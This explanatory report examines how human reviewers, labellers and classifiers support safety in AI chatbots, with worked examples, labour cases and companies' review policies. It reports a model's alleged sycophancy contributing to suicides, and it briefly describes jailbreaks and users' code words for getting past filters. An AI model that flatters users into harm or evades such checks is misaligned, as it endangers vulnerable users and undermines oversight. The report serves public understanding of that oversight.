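# Human review behind the safety of deployed AI products

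## The layers of protection in an AI product, and where people sit

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce replies, with other software around it. Some of that software, and part of the model's training, is meant to prevent harm, such as helping someone plan a shooting or encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. People also do part of this work, though companies tend to explain the safety of their products by how the model behaves. Contractors mark examples of good and bad text so that software can learn the difference. Employees read conversations that software has flagged as worrying, and someone decides whether to close an account or call the police.

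AI products have several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) sets out four stages: the model learns patterns from text, then learns to give helpful answers, then goes through safety tests, and after release the company monitors how people use it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar arrangement of usage policies, influence on training, tests for harmful outputs and real-time enforcement. Nobody expects any one layer to work every time. Safety engineers often compare the design to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where solid cheese in one slice covers a hole in another.

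### One dangerous message

Suppose a man has spent several evenings telling a chatbot how much he hates his former workplace. One night he asks how to get a rifle into the building.

The first layer he meets is trained behaviour, meaning whatever a model does by itself because of its training. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence", while still letting them discuss violence for historical or educational reasons. So the model should decline. It should also connect tonight's question with the earlier evenings, which is harder, because a message that looks harmless alone can be alarming as part of a pattern. If the man sounded suicidal, ChatGPT should show him local crisis services. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also become able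 to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). All of this can happen without any employee knowing about the man.

Classifiers run alongside the model and automatically score a message, image or account for a given kind of harm. A company can put one on the user's input, the model's output, or both. OpenAI's classifiers score text, images and audio in real time. Companies also use other tools, such as hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Anthropic's May 2025 report on safeguards lists real-time classifier guards separately from offline monitoring. A real-time classifier can stop a bad reply before our angry man reads it, while offline monitoring can only detect it afterwards.

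A high score or a complaint from another user can produce a flag, a signal that something may break the rules. The flag joins a review queue, and the items still waiting for a decision make up the backlog. The man may still be typing at this point, or he may have logged off.

Then a reviewer at OpenAI opens the conversation and can dismiss the flag, act on it, or escalate it to someone with more time, expertise or authority. OpenAI says it uses people here because automated systems may notice a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A reviewer might see that the man is writing a thriller, or that he has mentioned a date.

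If the reviewer finds a serious violation, the company closes the account, and the man can appeal. Most cases stop there. In a few, OpenAI also warns the parents of a teenager in acute distress, or the police. When a company reports a user to police on its own initiative, the report is called a referral. A referral can bring police to the man's door, whereas refusing him information or banning him from the chatbot leaves him at home with the same grievance and possibly the same rifle.

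### Before, during and after

People enter this path at three places. The earliest is labelling, which happens before the product is on sale. People mark examples as harmful or harmless, or as better or worse, so that a model or classifier can learn from them. FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023) quotes an account that OpenAI, to get such labels for the detector it planned to build into ChatGPT, sent tens of thousands of snippets of text, many of them very grim, to an outsourcing firm in Kenya from November 2021. Google has also used people for similar work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Casilli, reproduces a newspaper investigation by Varsha Bansal, which describes a technical writer from Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" and found on the first day that it consisted of rating and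 moderating text written by Google's AI.

"Before release" is a slightly loose label, because this work continues after release and feeds into the next version. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users). These contractors aren't looking for dangerous users, and any protection their ratings provide is for people who use a later model.

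The second place is during use, when a person answers a live request for help. Driverless-car companies employ remote staff who can guide a vehicle when it gets stuck. Chatbot companies mostly have no one in this role. When a conversation shows acute distress, OpenAI's software routes it to a different model, and if the user follows the chatbot's advice to contact a helpline, the person who responds doesn't work for OpenAI. The alerts to parents come closest to an exception, since OpenAI says that both its system and trained reviewers help detect the signs, but they lead to an automatic notice to the parent by email, text message or push notification, not a live conversation with the teenager.

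The third place is reading flagged items afterwards, which is what most people would picture as "human review". Companies other than OpenAI could also do this for a given conversation. Many businesses build products on another company's model, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for such developers, includes an internal human review system in its most comprehensive tier of safeguards. A message typed into a small company's app might therefore have possible reviewers at both that company and the model's provider, or at neither.

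OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* previews a scheme for customers with strict privacy requirements. Software would analyse their content without giving OpenAI staff access to it, discard the data, and keep only narrow signals about any abuse it detected. The first two layers can still work on such traffic, but a human reviewer would find it much harder to judge intent from these signals alone.

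### Catches, misses and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a classifier or reviewer identifies harmful items. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

Take 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly dangerous, and an invented classifier that looks rather good:

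| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1 per cent. But precision is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent, so about eleven of every twelve flags are on harmless conversations. Precision is low even though the classifier hasn't malfunctioned, because there are so many harmless conversations that 1 per cent of them far exceeds the number of dangerous ones. If only 10 of the 100,000 conversations were dangerous, the same classifier would produce 9 correct flags among roughly 1,009, and precision would drop below 1 per cent.

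Suppose people now read all 1,089 flags, and uphold 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and, mistakenly, 20 of the 999 harmless ones. About 80 per cent of the 101 cases they act on are now real, and 979 people have been spared a wrongful ban or a visit from the police. But the reviewers have also let 9 dangerous cases go, which lowers the whole system's recall to 81 per cent. They never saw the 10 dangerous cases that the classifier missed. Reviewers who only read flags can therefore improve precision a great deal, but they can't raise recall above the classifier's.

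### What dependence on people means

Dependence on human review is how much more harm would occur if the people were removed and everything else stayed the same. Written out:

*dependence = harm without the reviewers − harm with the reviewers*

The definition doesn't specify what happens to the flags once nobody reads them. In the example above, the company could let software act on all 1,089, including those on 999 harmless people. Or it could act on none, leaving the 81 dangerous users whom reviewers would have caught free to continue. Either choice increases harm, but to different people, so any estimate of dependence has to state which choice it assumes. Labels need a similar decision. If a model has already learned from labels, their effect remains after the labellers are gone, and it counts here as trained behaviour. The effect of losing the labellers would show up later, as new kinds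 of abuse appeared and no one labelled examples of them.

Neither the share of traffic that a person sees nor the share of enforcement decisions that a person makes is a good substitute for a measure of dependence, though both are much easier to get and are often used in its place.

A hypothetical AI product has 10 million conversations in a month. Software closes 9,000 accounts, nearly all for spam, and sends 1,000 harder conversations to reviewers. People therefore see 0.01 per cent of the traffic and make a tenth of the decisions. One of the 1,000 users is days away from an attack, but a reviewer recognises the danger and the police get there in time. Without reviewers, the model would still refuse to help and the software might even close the account, but the attack would go ahead. Preventing that one attack a month depends on people, even though they see so little of the traffic. People's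 share of the decisions can also overstate their effect. If the company had an employee confirm every spam closure, people would make all of the decisions, but if that employee always clicked "agree", removing the job would change nothing.

The real numbers are at least as lopsided as the invented ones. Rijo reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so there was roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, so the benefit per referral is unknown.

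One case shows how much can depend on a single decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI closed the account but said the usage did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", according to a statement quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Months later Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in an attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured 27. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,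 apologised to the town in a letter.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The automatic layers had found the account, and a handful of people then made a judgement about the user. The case adds little evidence that safety depends on human review under the strict definition, because a company with no reviewers wouldn't have called the police either. It is evidence that people made the critical decision, but it doesn't show whether such decisions usually go well.

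### Work that is mentioned but not measured

The companies disclose this work, but users have to go looking for the disclosure. OpenAI's policy page *Transparency & content moderation* says, "Our team may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions." In August 2025 the company wrote that a "small team" reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others, and may refer them to police. Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, noted that this came in the middle of a long post about mental health, and that readers were startled and angry. Someone who works with the prompts in Project Lily told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

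Researchers can learn little about human review from OpenAI's policy page, which doesn't give the number of reviewers, the typical delay between a flag and a decision, or the error rate. OpenAI does publish figures on government requests for user data. It reports receiving 224 requests for non-content data, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but it publishes no comparable figures on the people who read flags. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't listed the metrics it will contain. Outsiders therefore learn about delays largely from journalism such as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, which describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check.

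### Two views of where the safety comes from

With so little published, informed people can hold quite different opinions about how much the reviewers matter.

One view is that the model's trained behaviour provides nearly all the safety. It works immediately on every message, at any hour, including in private deployments that employees are not allowed to look into. When a model refuses a dangerous request, it prevents harm without needing a reviewer. People see only a small fraction of the traffic, often late, and only after software has selected it. If this view is right, total harm would barely change if a company lost its reviewers, and rapid growth in use would be little cause for worry as long as the model stayed well trained.

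The other view is that people do the most important part of the work. Harm is concentrated in a small share of conversations. A few users account for the deaths, and a refusal doesn't change what they intend to do. A person has to tell someone writing a thriller from someone planning a shooting, and be accountable for any decision to send police to a stranger's home. Those who hold this view expect serious harm to rise when reviewers leave or fall behind, even if the model refuses as reliably as before. They would add that the model's trained behaviour itself depends on human labels.

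The disagreement is partly about what to count. The model prevents nearly all harmful replies, but weighing harms by severity may change how much credit each layer gets. There is also a factual dispute about how often a reviewer's decision changes what happens to a dangerous user, and whether software could have made the same decision.

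## Human labels behind trained behaviour and automatic filters

The automatic layers of an AI product apply decisions that people made earlier. Before a model can help with a thriller but refuse to help plan a shooting, someone has to decide which requests it should help with and then build that decision into the software. Companies have mostly done this by paying people to label examples and rate answers, though models now do a growing share of the work.

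### From a written policy to a working filter

A classifier usually starts from a written policy. A policy on threats of violence, for example, has to define a threat and settle awkward cases such as song lyrics, news reports and jokes between friends. People then read examples and label each one as breaking the policy or complying with it. Training software then adjusts the classifier until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Because the classifier learns only from the labelled examples, not from the policy itself, it also picks up the labellers' mistakes and their guesses about anything the policy left open.

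Someone also has to choose the score at which the filter flags a message. A lower threshold raises recall but brings more false alarms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall for rare conversations about suicide or psychosis.

Human judgement shapes the chatbot itself a little less directly. People write good answers to difficult prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People also score or compare the model's answers, and developers use these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. The chatbot then answers many prompts, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters never see most of these answers, so a fairly small number of ratings can affect a huge number of later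 replies.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, or advised on the approach. The written policy was a set of detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond.

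The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree half the time, so 71 to 77 per cent isn't especially high. More labels would average out some of the differences, but they couldn't give the model a settled standard where clinicians don't have one.

### The Kenyan labellers

One of the best-documented cases of labelling for a safety filter dates from the year before ChatGPT's release. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this case, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers at Sama, the outsourcing firm to which OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets.

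OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. So OpenAI planned a detector that would learn from labelled examples. It could stop toxic replies before they reached the user and remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

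Under three contracts signed in late 2021, Sama split around three dozen workers into separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Workers would have had an average of nearly eight minutes per passage at Sama's figure but just over two minutes at 250, which is little time to read 1,000 words and apply a policy to them.

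The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama disputed this too, and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. Each label cost OpenAI between 45 cents and $1.61, depending on whose count of passages is right.

The project was small. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which at $12.50 an hour buys 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time employees. At Sama's pace, workers would label about 93,000 passages in that time. OpenAI may also have used other labelling firms, so the filter may have taken more human work than this.

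All four workers told Perrigo that the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Richard Mathenge, who spent months on the project with dozens of colleagues, told TIME that they "were dealing with serious trauma".

A written labelling policy can leave some cases unclear. In March 2022, a labeller was reading an explicit story in which a rape victim later appears to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the document containing her question has no reply. If she had to guess, the classifier learned from her guess as it did from every other label.

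In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. Within weeks, it cancelled all its work for the company. Sama blamed OpenAI's instructions about illegal content. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers instead blamed a TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

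Sama delivered its last labels that March, eight months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a detector it eventually built into the chatbot. The labels therefore still helped protect users after most of the labellers had moved to lower-paid projects and others had lost their jobs.

### Project Lily

OpenAI still uses people on a large scale, but much of their work now concerns the quality of answers. The clearest example is Project Lily, for which Cox found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and criticises a set of answers from ChatGPT. Under one instruction guide, answers should be accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

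A chatbot's warmth can become a safety problem. Several lawsuits allege that an earlier model, GPT-4o, flattered and agreed with users so readily that it contributed to suicides. The documents that Cox saw show contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. A filter for toxic words would help little here, because a polite, affectionate reply can still encourage a delusion.

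The work exposes users' private lives to strangers, including users who ask ChatGPT in their prompts to keep the contents to itself. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which tries to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. A job, a town and an illness can be enough to identify someone without a name, and the dashboard sometimes shows a summary above the prompt of the user's earlier questions and, in some cases, where they may live.

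Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. The practice isn't new. Fortune (2025) recalled a 2019 report that Facebook had paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats without telling them how it had obtained the recordings.

Project Lily is separate from the review of dangerous users, and its contractors don't work through a queue of flags. They have instructions to escalate any task "with potential safety concerns" or personal information, so one of them might come across the man asking about a rifle, but only by luck. If 500 contractors each read 100 prompts a day, five days a week, they would read one prompt a week for every 3,600 of the 900 million users.

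### When labels go stale

A label records how someone applied a policy on a particular day, and it can become outdated in more than one way.

The company may change the policy. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests had no categories for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot or signs of psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added both categories and reported scores for the model ChatGPT had been using since August. On a scale where 1 means no answer broke the policy, the August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. The update that followed the work with clinicians scored 0.976 and 0.926.

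The August model's replies were no worse than before, but many failed a standard that people had since written down and that earlier training hadn't properly covered. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the score of 0.273 doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of ordinary conversations about mental health went wrong. Someone had to decide that the missing categories mattered, because neither the model nor its existing tests would have supplied them.

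Users' language can change as well. People on social media write "unalive" for "kill", partly to get past filters, and a classifier trained before the word became common may not recognise it. The old labels are still correct, but they no longer cover the ways people talk about violence or suicide.

This second kind of decay is hard to see from the review queue. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the classifier caught 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 999 others. If a fifth of the dangerous users adopt a code word and the classifier catches only half of that group, it will catch 82 dangerous conversations instead of 90, and reviewers will receive 1,081 flags instead of 1,089. They are unlikely to notice the change, because the eight newly missed conversations never reach them. To learn that the classifier needs new examples, someone has to read a sample of unflagged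 conversations or trace a complaint back to the account.

### How far models have replaced the labellers

Developers can also use a model to generate fresh labels. Anthropic published an influential method for this, called constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its own answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, though in the original version people still rated answers for helpfulness.

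Anthropic extended the idea to classifiers in 2025. Its researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly concerning chemical and other weapons, used a model to generate synthetic examples of both, and trained classifiers on them. In Anthropic's automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. When the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than hiring dozens of people to label content and spares them the distress of reading it.

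A company can also filter content without collecting labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It takes a policy and a piece of content, and decides whether the content breaks the policy. A company can therefore change its rules and get decisions under the new ones the same day. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better, and a small classifier is also faster and cheaper to run on every message. A set of labels the size of Sama's therefore still has some value, at least for kinds of harm that stay fairly stable.

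OpenAI trains its chatbots on written policies too. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the safety guidelines and practises reasoning about them before it replies. OpenAI says its tests show that models trained this way apply the guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. This is why the company chose a reasoning model to take over conversations that show acute distress.

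Models now also write notes about individual users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for the task writes them, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. If the man mentioned his hatred of his former workplace on Monday and asked about the rifle in a new chat on Thursday, a summary could help ChatGPT connect the two without an employee reading either. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors.

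People still play a large part in deciding what the models should aim for. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, helped OpenAI decide when the software should write a safety summary and how long the chatbot should take it into account.

People and models divide the work of testing in a similar way. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped to produce 48,562 criteria for judging answers. The conversations were partly synthetic and partly came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. BiopharmaTrend reported that a model, GPT-4.1, then applied the criteria to the answers. It can grade any number of answers this way without the physicians having to set new criteria. *Introducing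 MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a later test, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop.

Both people and models supply hard examples for safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes jailbreak tests whose prompts came from attacker models. Other tests it describes use difficult conversations from real traffic and prompts from human red-teamers, people whose job is to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a section on performance in conversations that users had flagged.

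People are still needed in the tests even where models write most of the training data. If the same model, or a closely related one, writes the examples, learns from them and grades the result, a misreading of the policy can pass through every stage unnoticed. One way to look for such errors is to have people check the automatic grader's decisions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a 2026 test of AI's effects on people by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that the majority view of human experts matched its automatic judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases the experts reviewed.

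Models have therefore replaced much of the human labelling, but unevenly. They can now produce large numbers of labels for a harm that someone has already defined well. Companies still pay people to define the harm, to find cases that the definition handles badly, and, as Project Lily shows, to judge whether a reply would help the person who asked.

### What the model achieves without a reviewer

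Trained behaviour can prevent many harmful replies without a reviewer. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations. Another language model checked each answer for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The last column in this table shows the change in failure rate, calculated from the published scores.

| Category | August 2025 | October 2025 | Change in failures |
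|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | down 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | down 44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.782 | 0.834 | down 24% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | down 15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | up 12% |

The model improved a good deal on self-harm, a focus of the update, and less on violence. The slight decline on extremism may be noise. After the update, 11 per cent of the answers in the test on self-harm instructions still broke the policy, as did almost 17 per cent in the test on violent wrongdoing.

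Those failure rates are much higher than users would see in practice, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two equally good models each fail on a tenth of difficult prompts, but on different ones, a test made from the first model's failures would make the second look much better. This effect could account for part of the measured improvement, but it's unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one in mental health, from 0.273 to 0.926.

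OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automatic grading found that 91 per cent of its answers complied with the taxonomy, up from 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed 630 answers of this kind found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant answers had fallen by 65 per cent in real traffic. It also said the model was more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of long conversations, where earlier safeguards had tended to weaken.

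The different methods agree on the direction of change, which strengthens the evidence. But OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model, chose the test conversations and built the automatic grader. The clinicians provide some outside judgement, although OpenAI assembled their network, which also advised on the training. The estimate for real traffic is only relative, so a fall of 65 per cent could leave very few bad answers or quite a lot.

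The figures from May 2026 are more relevant to the case of the man with the rifle, because they concern danger that becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI wrote conversations to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported that safe responses within a single long conversation improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When the signs of danger were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others.

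OpenAI gave no starting rates with these percentages, but a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so one that rose by 52 per cent must have started at 66 per cent or lower. Before the change, the model therefore failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the tests where a threat to other people emerged across several conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the model failed in more than half. The tests were designed to be hard, but they cover the cases where a warning sign is easiest to miss.

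OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its system-level safeguards switched off, so the results measure trained behaviour more cleanly. It reported that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations, with significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The company graded its own model here as well, and it warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable because the policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures therefore isn't a reliable way to tell how much safer ChatGPT has become.

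All of these tests score the model's reply. They can show whether the model withheld instructions or suggested a helpline, but not whether the user called the helpline or found the instructions elsewhere.

Outside testers support the claim of progress but have also found weaknesses that may not show in the headline figures. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in role-play or creative writing. No real users took part, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic.

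*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct users to help. A model that recognises a suicidal user but doesn't mention a crisis line has failed at the easier of the two tasks.

Teenagers may get less protection than the averages suggest. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but other advertised protections failed, and some worked less well in the new mode than before it. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. OpenAI's own tests of Astra, published after the launch but before this assessment, had found improvements for under-18s in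 all six categories measured, including self-harm and eating disorders.

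## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

A company's staff will normally learn about the man with the rifle only if something flags the conversation and a reviewer then opens it. AI companies describe this process in policy pages, privacy notices and contract terms, and the rules differ a good deal between products.

### From flag to appeal at OpenAI

The process OpenAI described in April 2026 starts with software that analyses what users write and how they behave. The company uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists, and also takes reports from users and outsiders. The result is a flag on a conversation or a whole account. OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of flags or the score that triggers one, so an outsider can't tell whether the man's question about the rifle would be flagged.

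Trained staff then assess the flag. They can read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, so a reviewer could read the man's complaints about his former workplace from earlier evenings. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems. It doesn't say how many reviewers there are, how long a flag usually waits, or whether the reviewers are employees or contractors.

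OpenAI also leaves unclear whether a person reviews every flagged conversation. In the April post, OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation when it is flagged. Its policy page, updated six days later, says only that the team "may" review flagged content. Both statements could be true if software sorts the flags first, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

A reviewer can dismiss a flag, act on it, escalate it or give it a lower priority. In a busy queue, a low-priority case might wait a long time, and OpenAI doesn't say what happens to such cases.

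A limited number of cases show signs of serious real-world harm, and OpenAI escalates these to investigators with more context and expertise. The investigators assess the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The criteria, which OpenAI has described only in outline, matter most when the investigators are considering a referral to police.

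If staff find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. For lesser violations, it can send a warning or stop the user from sharing certain content. It considers the severity of the violation, any earlier ones and what the law requires. The April description doesn't include how many bans software imposes without a reviewer, or how often banned users return.

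The user can appeal by email or through customer support. OpenAI says in its April post that it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, but in its policy page it says only that it may reassess the decision and may tell users why it acted. OpenAI doesn't say in either document whether someone other than the original reviewer handles the appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer complained that an "AI-assisted support" message had rejected an appeal without any human explanation. This account is unverified, and a person may have made the decision before software wrote the message.

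### Who reads flagged messages elsewhere

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from several developers through its Bedrock service. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised business customers "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs", but AWS no longer makes that promise for every model. In the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS says its staff may review traffic from Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that a classifier has flagged. The same edition describes only automated analysis for OpenAI's closed models, apart from checks on suspected child sexual abuse images. The old wording still appears in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, which covers a different Amazon service.

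The exception for Fable follows a change at Anthropic. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required all prompts and answers from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this overrode earlier agreements to retain nothing. Anthropic says none of its staff can read these conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for instance after a flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. When a customer uses Fable through Bedrock, however, the data stays with AWS, which doesn't share it with Anthropic. The reader of an alarming message could therefore be at Anthropic or at Amazon, depending on where the customer bought access.

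On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Microsoft says AI models review the sample first by default, and authorised employees review it "as necessary". It added the AI review to its documentation in November 2024. The employees need a manager's approval for access and look up particular requests by their identification numbers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees must also be located there.

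Some Azure customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes both data storage and human review. In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" without that review. Companies rarely acknowledge, as Microsoft does here, that their reviewers improve detection, but Microsoft gives no estimate of how much. Automated review can continue for these customers, and if it detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask them to turn human review back on or risk losing access.

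Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers its consumer chatbot, says that employees and outside contractors read some chats to improve the product and others to keep it safe. Users can stop the product improvement reviews by turning off the Keep activity setting or using a temporary chat, but they can't stop the safety reviews. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers during that time to protect users and the public. If a person reviews an ordinary chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy.

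Google treats businesses differently. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which applies to developers who connect their software to Gemini, allows authorised employees to read flagged material and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. Google retains these developers' prompts and answers for 55 days. Google Cloud, its larger platform, may log suspicious prompts for authorised employees to assess, though customers can ask to opt out of the logging. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", Google Cloud limits human review to customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default. This exemption is slightly surprising, because the label suggests a model with looser limits on cybersecurity work.

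Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic to look for abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. Microsoft's current documentation gives no retention period for Azure, but Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, said it was up to 30 days.

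| Service | Who may read flagged content | How long the company keeps content | Who can avoid human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | OpenAI reviewers | Usually up to 30 days | Approved customers, with exceptions |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | Approved Anthropic reviewers | 30 days, longer in some flagged cases | Eligible businesses, for Fable only |
| Gemini consumer apps | Google staff and contractors | Up to three years after review | Nobody, for safety review |
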